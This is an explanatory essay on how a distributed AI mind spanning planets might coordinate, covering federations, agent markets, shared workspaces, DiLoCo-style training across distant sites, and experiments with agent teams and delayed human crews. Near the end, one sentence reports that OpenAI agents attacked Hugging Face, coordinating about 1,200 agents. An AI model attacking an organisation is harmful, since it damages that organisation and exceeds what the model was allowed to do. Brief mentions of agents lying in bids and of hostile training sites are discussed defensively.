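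A single centre is easier to justify over longer distances, because reading then takes up a smaller share of the total time. But its orders are also based on older data by the time they take effect, so it can manage only slow matters well and must leave quick responses to the distant nodes.

A centre's attention is limited as well. In a model by Dewatripont and Bolton (1994), recipients need time to absorb each message, but they can reduce that time by specialising in one kind of information. Efficient networks in the model are nonetheless centralised, and members delegate work only when they are overloaded. This partly supports Genewein and colleagues' argument, because a centre that absorbs information faster can do more itself.

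However, the members of an AI collective may be as fast as the centre. If they are copies of it, and the centre can absorb a report in a thousandth of the time a copy takes to produce it, the centre can keep up with 1,000 copies. Faster hardware doesn't change this number, because the copies also produce reports faster. With a million copies, the centre has to ignore most reports or have other copies summarise them. The centre could itself consist of many copies working in parallel, but they would need some way to coordinate.

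Van Zandt and Radner give a further reason why central decisions can get worse as an organisation grows. They consider a firm that must forecast the total demand from many sales offices. A large firm benefits because random changes in demand at different offices partly cancel out, and because news from one office may help it forecast demand at another. But combining the information takes time, and the more recent news the firm uses from one office, the less it can use from the others. If the firm splits into divisions that each make their own forecast, headquarters still has to combine the forecasts before it can set total output. The firm can avoid this delay only by letting the divisions set their own output.

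This doesn't always limit an organisation's size. Van Zandt and Radner show that under some conditions a large firm still does better than a small one, because it can combine fresh data about some offices with older data about others. They also cite two studies by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms and more decentralised decisions. These are only correlations, but they go against the expectation that better communication leads to central control. One explanation Van Zandt and Radner offer is that better technology also makes each firm's surroundings change faster. The same could happen in a distributed mind if all its parts sped up together.

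### What a federation should decide together

The members of a federation can vote on joint decisions or leave them to a council. Each member decides everything else using its own fresh data.

The powers reserved to the whole must be few, or at least members must seldom need them. Suppose a node on Mars makes one decision a second, each depending on the one before, and some decisions need Earth's approval, which takes 44 minutes. If one decision in a hundred needs approval, the average time per decision rises from one second to 27. At one in 2,640, the node spends half its time waiting. At one in 100,000, the delay adds less than 3% to the average.

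A matter belongs on the list if a local mistake could do lasting damage to other members and the decision can wait for a round trip. When it can't wait, the members can agree on a rule beforehand and let each node apply it. For a swarm, the division might look like this:

| Matter | What the whole decides | What each member decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orbits | Right-of-way rules | How to avoid a particular collision |
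| Energy | Each member's share for the year | How to spend its share |
| Common records | The format and the rules for final entries | What to observe and record |
| Research | Which experiments are too dangerous for the others | Everything else |
| The part of the code that sets the common goal | Every change | Nothing |

A federation also needs a way to reassign a power when a member stops answering. Designers of distributed systems often use a *lease*, a permission that expires at a set time. For example, Earth might let Mars control a relay satellite for 24 hours at a time. If a round trip takes 44 minutes, Mars has to request a renewal at least 44 minutes before the lease ends. If Mars falls silent, Earth waits until the lease has expired, allows a little extra for clock errors, and gives control to another node. Mars can tell from its own clock that it has lost control, even if it can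 no longer receive messages. A shorter lease would let Earth replace a failed node sooner, but a lease of less than an hour would expire before a renewal could arrive, unless Earth sent renewals without being asked.

Curtis and colleagues describe two methods of joint work that would suit a loose federation. One is *evolutionary algorithms*, in which each region generates many solutions to a problem, keeps the best and varies them. Regions exchange solutions when their orbits bring them close, so the swarm never has to stop and wait for every region. Losing a node does little harm, and different conditions in different regions keep the solutions varied.

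The other method is a *mixture of experts*, in which specialised models handle different kinds of problem and a selection mechanism sends each problem to a suitable one. In a swarm, this selection could happen locally. The experts might work for long periods without outside input and exchange results or updates only occasionally. Curtis and colleagues note that such methods are not ideal for builders who want a single mind.

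A federation is weakest when a member breaks the rules. If a node ten light-minutes away uses more than its share of energy, the others' response will reach it at least 20 minutes later. They may also be unable to force it to comply, since it controls its own machines. Leases help only with things the others can withhold, such as access to a relay or a beam of power.

### Markets and agent economies

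A market can allocate work even if no node knows what all the others can do. In the *contract net protocol*, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a node with a task announces it to the others. Nodes that can do the task send bids, the first node awards the contract to the best bidder, and the winner does the work and reports the result. Any node can award one contract and carry out another.

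The auction takes one more round trip than an order to a chosen node. The announcement, bids, award and result each have to cross the link, which takes 88 minutes in total when Mars is 22 light-minutes away. An order and its result take 44 minutes. Both methods also need time for the work itself. The auction is therefore worthwhile only if it finds a worker that would finish at least 44 minutes sooner than the node that would have received the order, which rules out quick tasks.

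Bidders also have to wait a long time to learn whether they have won. A node can keep capacity free for every bid and risk sitting idle, or bid for several jobs with the same capacity and risk winning more than it can do. Fixed price lists avoid the extra round trip by letting buyers order at once, but the listed node may already be busy when the order arrives.

Prices can also convey information in a few bytes, which saves a great deal of bandwidth, though the message takes just as long to arrive. If a solar storm damages collectors on one side of a swarm, the price of energy rises, and users elsewhere cut back on their least valuable work without having to learn what happened. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that people can make prompt use of what they know about their own circumstances only if decisions are decentralised, and he saw prices as the way to coordinate those decisions.

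Old price data can even make a market unstable. Suppose, for example, that at each step a market moves the price back towards its balanced level by a fraction g of the gap that it observed d steps ago. The swings die out only if

g < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

If the data are one step old, g must be below 1. If they are ten steps old, the limit is about 0.15, and at 100 steps it is below 0.016. With larger corrections, the market keeps reacting to shortages that have already ended, and the swings get bigger. A market with long delays has to adjust its prices slowly or do most of its trading locally. A central planner who corrects shortages using old reports faces the same limit.

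Some researchers expect advanced AI to take the form of such a market. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that general AI capabilities could come from many specialised services instead of a single agent. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the idea that a market in services could produce groups of AI agents with superhuman abilities without anyone designing them. They also draw on Tomašev and colleagues' (2025) work on *virtual agent economies*, in which auctions, prices and methods for assigning credit coordinate agents that respond to local incentives. Genewein and colleagues think such an economy might solve problems that none of its participants understands.

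Groups can gain from working in parallel and from specialisation, because members with different skills can do things that similar members can't. Genewein and colleagues suggest that specialisation could lead to more specialisation, if a group used the resources it saved to add members and develop further specialities. But they observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with one general model receiving different instructions, and that most of the gain comes from parallel work. It is still an open question whether a group of near-identical models could benefit in the way a varied human group does. Because identical copies have the same skills, an auction among them would show little more than which copies are free and nearby.

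*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working market for language-model agents. The platform is designed for millions of agents, most of which are only database entries until they are needed for a task. A planning agent splits the user's request into subtasks without choosing who will do them, and an ordinary program checks that the subtasks have no circular dependencies. A second agent then looks for workers by searching the agents' profiles and broadcasting a call for proposals, to which agents can reply with bids. A ranking model scores the candidates on how well their skills fit the task, their past performance, their price and their fit with the user's conditions.

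While a worker is busy, Holos saves the state of the task and pauses the planner until a message arrives. Nie and colleagues designed this for tasks that take hours or days, but it would work equally well for a worker that is light-hours away. An evaluator scores each result from 0 to 10, and the planner can accept the result, order another attempt or change the rest of the plan. The scores affect each agent's credit and so its chances of winning later contracts.

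Holos still has a centre, because the platform sets the economic rules and manages the shared pool of money. Nie and colleagues plan to decentralise the pool later. A version with workers on several planets would have to do this, or workers on a different planet from the pool would have to wait at least as long as a signal takes to reach it and return before a payment was confirmed.

Markets fail when prices leave out some of the costs. A node that sells cheap computing may not pay for the debris it leaves in its neighbours' orbits. Bids can also be false. Nodes that only want the whole to succeed have no reason to lie about their costs, but an agent that wants to earn as much as possible does. Holos holds back part of an agent's earnings until it has taken part in further tasks, which discourages agents from leaving once they are paid. Such rules bring back some of the central supervision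 that a market was supposed to replace.

### A workspace that everyone can read

The nodes could also write what they know in a common place where any of them can use it. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand speech. Its specialist modules watched a shared data structure, the *blackboard*, and added hypotheses to it instead of calling on one another directly. One module might add the hypothesis that a stretch of sound was a certain syllable, a second might combine syllables into words, and a third might use grammar to predict the next word. Each hypothesis had a credibility rating, and a scheduler chose which module to run next.

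Programmers can easily add or replace a module in a blackboard system because each module doesn't need information about which others exist. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky instead described the mind as a large number of agents that have no intelligence of their own. An agent that builds towers out of toy blocks turns on other agents that find, grasp and place a block, but it has almost no information about how they work. Such agents don't need a shared record, and many couldn't interpret one another's signals. If an agent's subordinates stay in conflict for too long, that agent loses influence and other agents take over. A distributed mind could use a similar rule to avoid waiting indefinitely for two distant nodes to resolve a conflict.

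Hearsay-II ran on a single computer, where modules could read new entries almost immediately. If the blackboard were on Earth, a node on Mars would always see an old version, and its own contributions would arrive late. Two nodes might spend 20 minutes on the same problem before either learned that the other had started. Each planet could instead keep its own copy of the blackboard and merge it with the others, as it would a set of observations that only grows. A node would then change a rating by adding a new entry.

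Traffic also grows quickly with the number of nodes. If a million nodes each write a one-kilobyte entry every second and every node receives all of them, each node receives a gigabyte a second and the network has to deliver a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a second. Doubling the number of nodes would quadruple the number of deliveries. Each node would also have to check a million entries a second for anything relevant to it. Holos reduces this burden by sending its calls for proposals only to agents that have subscribed to the topic.

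A shared workspace also spreads errors, since one convincing but false entry can mislead every reader. Genewein and colleagues list protection against cascades of persuasion and malicious members among the open problems for groups of AI agents. If each entry includes its source and evidence, readers can at least trace an error and withdraw any conclusions based on it. Delay gives distant clusters some protection, because a warning may reach them before they act on the false entry.

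Holos already handles files differently for near and distant nodes. Agents on the platform's own machines use a shared file system, while remote agents send and fetch files through secure transfers. The planner refers to files in the same way wherever they are stored. A swarm could similarly give each cluster its own blackboard and send only finished results to clusters ten minutes away.

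## Keeping copies of one learned model in step

Sharing a file gives a distant cluster another cluster's findings, but it doesn't make the cluster better at finding things itself. A language model's skills lie in its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can already keep the parameters of separate copies similar while the copies learn, even when the links between them are slow.

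They do this mainly because large AI systems are outgrowing single buildings. In Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (2026), researchers from Ohio State University say operators are starting to link data centres in different regions because one site may lack the power, cooling or space.

### Training in rounds

A model learns in small steps. At each step it predicts some text, and a program calculates the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In ordinary *data-parallel* training, several groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, work on different text and average their gradients at every step. No group can take its next step until it receives the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized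 training over the internet scale* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication training lets each of M sites take many steps alone. One round works as follows:

1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data. Site m ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site sends the change in its parameters, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
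4. An *outer optimiser* averages these changes and uses the average, Δ, to update θ.
5. All sites restart from the new θ.

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the sites' parameters. If a parameter starts at 10 and ends at 8 on one site and 9 on the other, its new value is 8.5.

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published this version in 2017 as *federated averaging*, a way to train models on phones without collecting users' data. A server sends the model to some of the phones, each phone trains it on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models, giving more weight to phones with more data. This became known as *federated learning*, although the phones don't govern themselves like the members of a federation.

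Google DeepMind adapted the method to language models in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Its outer optimiser has *momentum*, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. Changes that recur in every round build up, while those that keep reversing largely cancel. According to a 2026 ZDNet Korea article, the original DiLoCo training across eight sites matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

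### Why averaging works

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a useless network if the two started from different random parameters. Suppose unit 1 responds to input A and unit 2 to input B in one network, and the units have swapped roles in the other. Both networks work equally well, but in their average each unit responds as much to A as to B, so the averaged network can't distinguish the two inputs.

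Copies that start from the same parameters mostly keep the same roles for the same units. Near that start, the error often behaves like the height of a bowl, where each point is a set of parameters. When it does, averaging the parameters of two copies gives an error no higher than the average of their errors. The error may be lower than either copy's, because each copy also picks up random changes from the text it happened to see, and averaging cancels some of them.

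McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two small networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from different examples. The averaged network made fewer errors than either original when both had started from the same random weights, but it was much worse than both when they had started from different ones.

Averaging stops working once the copies have moved so far apart that a ridge of high error lies between them. Long rounds, large steps and differences in the sites' data all push them apart. Nobody has a full theory of where the limit is. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the averaged change is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual theory of gradient methods doesn't fully apply. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

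### What separation costs

Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes with H = 30 and measured their *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The table compares these losses with those from ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
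| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | no result |

The method beats ordinary training even with one site, because the outer momentum helps by itself. The effect of separation is therefore better measured against the method's own one-site result. By that measure, results were 1.5% worse with eight sites at 2.4 billion parameters, and 0.5% worse with four sites at 10 billion.

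Larger models lose less from being trained across separate sites, at least up to a point. The penalty for four sites fell from 2.0% to 0.3% as the models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but it stayed at about 0.3% at 4 and 10 billion. The researchers predicted the training settings for the two largest models from the smaller ones instead of tuning them, so the penalty may not really have levelled off.

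They also fitted a formula in which the loss is proportional to

N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of sites. Doubling the number of sites raises the loss by about 0.8%, which a model with 9% more parameters, trained on correspondingly more text, would make up for. For a thousand sites, the formula gives a loss 8% higher than for one, equivalent to making the model less than half as large. But that is a long extrapolation from experiments with at most eight sites.

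Longer rounds also reduce quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measures quality by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Sites | Averaging at every step | H = 128 | H = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 34.13 | 35.35 | 36.37 |
| 4 | 34.12 | 33.33 | 35.99 |

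With four sites, rounds of 128 steps did slightly better than averaging at every step, but rounds of 512 steps did worse in both cases. Charles and colleagues tried rounds of up to 300 steps and found that larger models lost less from long rounds.

Other teams have had less success. The forum discussion *INTELLECT-1 Release: The First Globally Trained 10B Parameter Model* describes a 2024 experiment in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four sites that communicated every 125 steps. The model needed 20% more computing to match one trained on a single cluster. Acker and colleagues (2025) also got worse results with their version of DiLoCo than with ordinary training. Separation may therefore do little harm only when engineers tune the method well.

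The reduction in bandwidth is much larger than these losses. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links must be for the chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits a second, and training in rounds of 300 steps needed 0.7.

### Sending the model in pieces

If every site sends all its parameters at the end of a round, the link sits idle for most of the round and then has to carry everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. The sites also keep training while a fragment is being sent.

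All sites still had to keep the same pace, so one slow site could hold up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program, the *syncer*, collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, updates them and sends them back. In their experiments the model has 24 fragments and the syncer updates one per step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. A site receives the new values two steps after sending its own, and never stops to wait for them.

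The blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the project's team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links that carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

Others have trained larger models, but the evidence for the largest is weaker. Covenant-72B, from the Bittensor network, has 72 billion parameters. Its rival 0G Labs (2026) says 70 contributors trained it. 0G Labs claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over links of one gigabit a second, using the method in *DiLoCoX* (2025). The claim comes from a press release, and a slow link doesn't prove that the machines were far apart. The company has promised to retrain the model in public and release it. For comparison, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew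 when it wrote *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* was Llama 4 Behemoth, with two trillion parameters.

A very large swarm might also avoid relying on a single syncer. *NoLoCo* (2025), from the company Gensyn, has each site average part of its parameters with one randomly chosen partner at a time. In its tests, perplexity was up to 4% better than DiLoCo's. Nodes in a swarm could choose nearby partners more often, so that changes spread from neighbour to neighbour, although the copies in distant regions might then diverge.

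### Late, failed and hostile sites

The parameters of separate copies don't have to match exactly, which makes training easier than keeping a bank's records. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare their design to the choice between consistency and availability that Gilbert and Lynch studied. Ordinary training requires all chips to have the same parameters, so one failure can stop the whole run. Their design lets the copies differ for a while, so training continues despite the failure.

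To test this, they simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Conventional training that can drop broken groups of chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training across eight independent sites. The resulting five-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text tests, at 69.7 and 69.8.

Slow sites require a compromise. In another experiment, eight sites used two types of chip, and the slowest site was 18% slower than the fastest before the researchers added further random differences.

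| The syncer updates a fragment when | Useful work | Text score | Image score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight sites have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One site has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One site has reported, after a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The extra wait lasts at most one training step and happens while the sites are computing anyway. It works because most sites are only slightly late. A site on Mars would be too late every time, so a syncer on Earth would regularly update the model without it.

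The simulated failures made sites stop or slow down, but didn't make them send false changes. Plain averaging doesn't protect against false changes. If five sites send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one parameter, the average is 10.8, mostly because of one site. The median, or middle value, is still 1.0. The syncer can also cap the size of each change, or test whether a change reduces the error on text it has kept back.

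These defences can miss a hostile site that makes small changes in the same direction in every round. They can also reject honest changes from a site with unusual data, because those changes look like outliers too. A voting procedure would ensure that all sites accept the same update, but that update could still be bad.

### When the sites' data differ

In most of these experiments, each site receives a random share of one collection of text. Nodes on different planets would learn from different surroundings, and when their data differ, long rounds can pull the model towards the wrong answer.

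An invented example with one parameter, x, shows why. Earth's data favour x = 10 and Mars's favour x = 0, but errors matter more on Earth. The error is 9(x − 10)²/2 on Earth and x²/2 on Mars, so the total is lowest at x = 9. Each site repeatedly moves x by 0.01 times its own gradient, and the sites average their values after H steps. Over many rounds, x settles at

x = 10(1 − 0.91^H) / (2 − 0.99^H − 0.91^H)

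| Steps per round (H) | Final value of x |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 5.0 |

In a long round, each site reaches its own best value, and the average of these values doesn't reflect how much worse an error is on Earth. If both sites had the same best value, x would settle there however long the round was.

McMahan and colleagues saw a milder problem when they gave most simulated phones examples of only two of the ten digits. Federated averaging still worked, but extra training on each phone reduced the number of rounds only about threefold, compared with 35-fold or more when all phones had similar data.

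The sites could exchange some of their raw data, or use shorter rounds where the link allows. They could also average only part of the model and let each site keep some parameters for local conditions. The copies would then differ even right after an exchange, but a copy on Mars may need information that is of no use on Earth.

### Training between Earth and Mars

Suppose that Earth and Mars train one model together, and each round has H = 500 steps of 10 seconds. A round then lasts 83 minutes, while a signal's round trip takes at most 44 minutes. If delay were the only limit, Mars could send its changes to Earth and receive new parameters before the next round ended.

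Bandwidth is the tighter limit. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending it at one gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours.

| Link speed | Time to send two terabytes | Training steps in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 64,000 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1,600 |
| 3.2 gigabits a second | 83 minutes | 500 |
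| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 16 |

The first row is the speed that NASA's experimental laser link to the Psyche spacecraft reached in 2024 from 226 million kilometres away, well within the range of distances between Earth and Mars. At that speed, the copy on each planet would have to train alone for 64,000 steps between exchanges, over a hundred times as long as the longest rounds in the experiments above. A larger model would take longer to update. The 72-trillion-parameter model that Epoch AI imagines in its study of AI's power needs would take 13 days at a gigabit a second. Sending each change as a four-bit number instead of a 16-bit one would cut all these times to a quarter.

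Above about six gigabits a second, the 44-minute round trip takes longer than the transmission, so a faster link helps less and less. The delay also causes problems for methods that train while messages travel. In the system of Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a site overwrites its fragment when the new version arrives, so it loses the training steps it took on that fragment while waiting, or two out of every 24. With a 44-minute round trip, a site on Mars would lose 264 out of every 500.

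Mars could instead add its latest local changes to the new version, but the evidence that overlapping does little harm comes from delays of a few steps. The planets could also stop training and wait. If each sends its changes to the other and calculates the average itself, the wait is only the one-way trip of up to 22 minutes, and with a very fast link their chips would be idle about a fifth of the time.

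A site near a star four light-years away would have the opposite problem. Sending the model would still take only 4.4 hours at a gigabit a second, but a reply would take more than eight years, or about 26 million steps. A three-month training run has fewer than 800,000 steps, so each site could finish more than 30 such runs before a reply arrived. By then the copies would probably be too different to average.

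The sites could still learn from each other by *distillation*, in which one model trains on another's answers, because this doesn't require their parameters to correspond. A site could send a finished model for the recipient to question locally for as long as needed, though the model's knowledge would be four years old on arrival.

### What merged copies have in common

Merging parameters gives all the copies similar skills and may slow any drift in goals that training causes, but it doesn't give them each other's experiences. A running copy keeps the details of its current task in its working memory or in files, and averaging parameters doesn't change either. Even if the copy later trains on a record of the task, that record is only a small part of what shapes the model's billions of parameters, and the merged model may not be able to recall it.

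Copies with equal skills can still make different decisions, because copies on different planets receive different inputs. Suppose the copy on Mars learns to repair a type of pump and mends one that supplies a greenhouse. After the next merger, the copy on Earth may be better at repairing such pumps, but it won't know that this one is working again. It needs a message to tell it that, which takes a few bytes and can arrive hours before the parameters do.

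## Experiments with networks of agents and people

Copies of an AI with equal skills and good communication links can still work together badly, for instance by doing the same job twice. Researchers have measured how groups of AI agents and groups of people perform under different patterns of communication, but they have seldom varied how long messages take to arrive.

### Small teams of AI agents

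*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers end to end. In a *centralised* team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate one another. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

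The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Teams had at most four agents, which together had about as many rounds of reasoning as the single agent. The study therefore tests whether splitting a fixed amount of effort helps, and provides little evidence about the effect of adding more. The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the tasks and the relative change for three kinds of team.

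| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the leader then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a stone wall in three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. The team used much of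 its effort on messages about the task.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each kind of team made only 160 attempts at fixing software (20 problems with each of eight models), and the centralised team's loss there is less than two percentage points. Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, because one of the two numbers it is based on could easily be zero, and because decentralised teams still gained a little on office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

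The study's measure of error amplification is an estimate, based on the text that the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It doesn't count wrong answers. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because the leader caught some mistakes before they reached the final answer. Averaged over four of the tasks, independent teams failed only 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of the time, compared with 53%). Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, error amplification no longer helped to predict success.

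Independent teams did worse than decentralised ones on every task in the table, which seems to favour communication, but the experiment probably makes isolation look worse than it has to be. The program that joined the independent teams' answers did not compare them or pick the best. A distributed mind whose parts worked in isolation could still check their results against one another at the end.

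### Time, tokens and delay

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a larger gain from a team that was free to use more computation. A lead agent splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and send back summaries. With Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on one of Anthropic's internal tests. For example, the team listed the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, while the single agent failed after slow searches made one at a time.

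The team also processed far more text. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat, and that a team uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading more rather than from being organised as a team. When Kim and colleagues held the number of reasoning rounds roughly equal, their best teams did only 9% better than a single agent on web research, although the tests and models were different.

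Early versions of Anthropic's system had trouble with delegation. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic improved delegation by giving each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Such instructions would matter even more over long distances, because a subagent on Mars that asked Earth what an order meant might wait 44 minutes for the reply.

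The lead agent also had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish, and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. If each of ten subagents has a 5% chance of running late, at least one delays the batch about 40% of the time. Anthropic expected that letting agents work without waiting would be faster but would make it harder to keep them consistent.

Instead of using a team, a builder can let one agent think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that the usual performance curves stop before an agent fills its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that goes further has to continue from a compressed summary of its own work. Ord guesses that thinking for longer then brings smaller gains, so a larger team might become competitive. But ten agents that each nearly fill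 a window can't read all of one another's work either, so they also have to exchange summaries. He thinks teams may have a real advantage but finds it hard to specify.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that more agents mainly help to get through many problems faster. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that the data are limited and that better ways to divide up problems could change this conclusion.

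Signal delay adds to these diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that a job takes one agent 100 hours. Five of those hours go to steps that must be done in order, and the other 95 can be divided evenly among agents. A team split between Earth and Mars would have to stop for 44 minutes at every exchange while signals made the round trip.

| Agents | Hours without delay | Hours with 20 exchanges | Hours with 100 exchanges |
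| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 10 | 15 | 29 | 88 |
| 100 | 6 | 21 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 20 | 78 |

Once a team has 100 agents, adding more makes little difference, but cutting the number of exchanges from 100 to 20 saves almost 59 hours. A team that can't reduce its exchanges would do better to put everybody on one planet.

### Very large groups

A group of millions might show abilities that a team of four doesn't. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such abilities on MoltBook, a social media platform where more than two million AI agents post and comment without human scripts. The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted prepared problems. The researchers counted the agents on MoltBook as collectively intelligent if, as a group, they outperformed their best member working alone.

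They first posted 2,158 very hard questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam. Only 35 received any comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three, or 0.14% of all the questions. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. This comparison mostly measures whether anybody replied. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions were right three times, GPT-5.2 five times and Claude seven times, but these numbers are too small to establish much.

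Li and colleagues also tested whether the comments could help another model. They removed the comments that gave an explicit answer and showed the rest of the discussion to nine models. Three did better with it, one did the same and five did worse. The largest change was four questions out of 35. GPT-5.2 gained two questions from reading the comments, but its unaided score also differed by two questions between two parts of the study, so the discussions had no clear effect either way. Over three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and only 9% contained any substantial reasoning.

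Two easier tests suggest that ability wasn't the main obstacle. In one, the researchers posted 103 school-level maths problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. In the other, an agent only had to continue a count by posting the next number. Of the 50 counting posts, 35 got no reply, and just 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the count correctly.

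Agents on MoltBook have no shared task and no duty to answer one another. The study is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't make a group intelligent, but it provides little evidence about groups whose members have a common goal and assigned work.

AI companies have since begun to train models for joint work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message those agents and encouraging them to reach objectives together. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board, according to Pathways AI. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. It's hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed without a comparison to one agent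 with the same total computing power. But these examples show that not all large groups of agents are as silent as the one on MoltBook, and that results from 2025 models may underestimate what newer models can do together.

Organisation still matters when models are capable. The software company Cursor asked an old and a new version of its agent swarm to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, every configuration of the new swarm passed all the tests, while the old one got stuck in conflicts between its own edits. The new swarm, which could save 1,000 sets of changes to the code per second, had other problems. Planning agents sometimes built the same idea twice in incompatible ways when they didn't know about one another, and blocked each other with competing edits when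 they did. Cursor had the agents write their decisions in shared design documents and link the code to them, so that an automatic check could find mismatches. These are the company's own results on a single project, but they suggest that sharing a few firm decisions can work better than sharing nothing or communicating constantly.

### People who work under delay

Space agencies have delayed messages between crews and controllers to prepare for flights to Mars. In a 2016 study by Kintz and colleagues, three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 support staff on Earth did some tasks normally and others with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. With the delay, participants reported worse communication, lower well-being and more stress. In interviews, the astronauts said the delay was most disruptive when a task needed a lot of discussion or left the crew little freedom to decide. However,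 the sample of astronauts was very small, and participants rated their own performance.

Frank and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomous Mission Operations*, tested crews and controllers in a mock spacecraft on Earth. They simulated routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies with communication delays of a few seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds. When the teams worked as they would on the space station today, the crew's workload rose as the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds. When they had text messages, better displays of procedures and better warning systems, the crew's workload stayed level or fell. Much of the added workload therefore came from using methods suited to short delays, and the crew could avoid it by doing more on their own.

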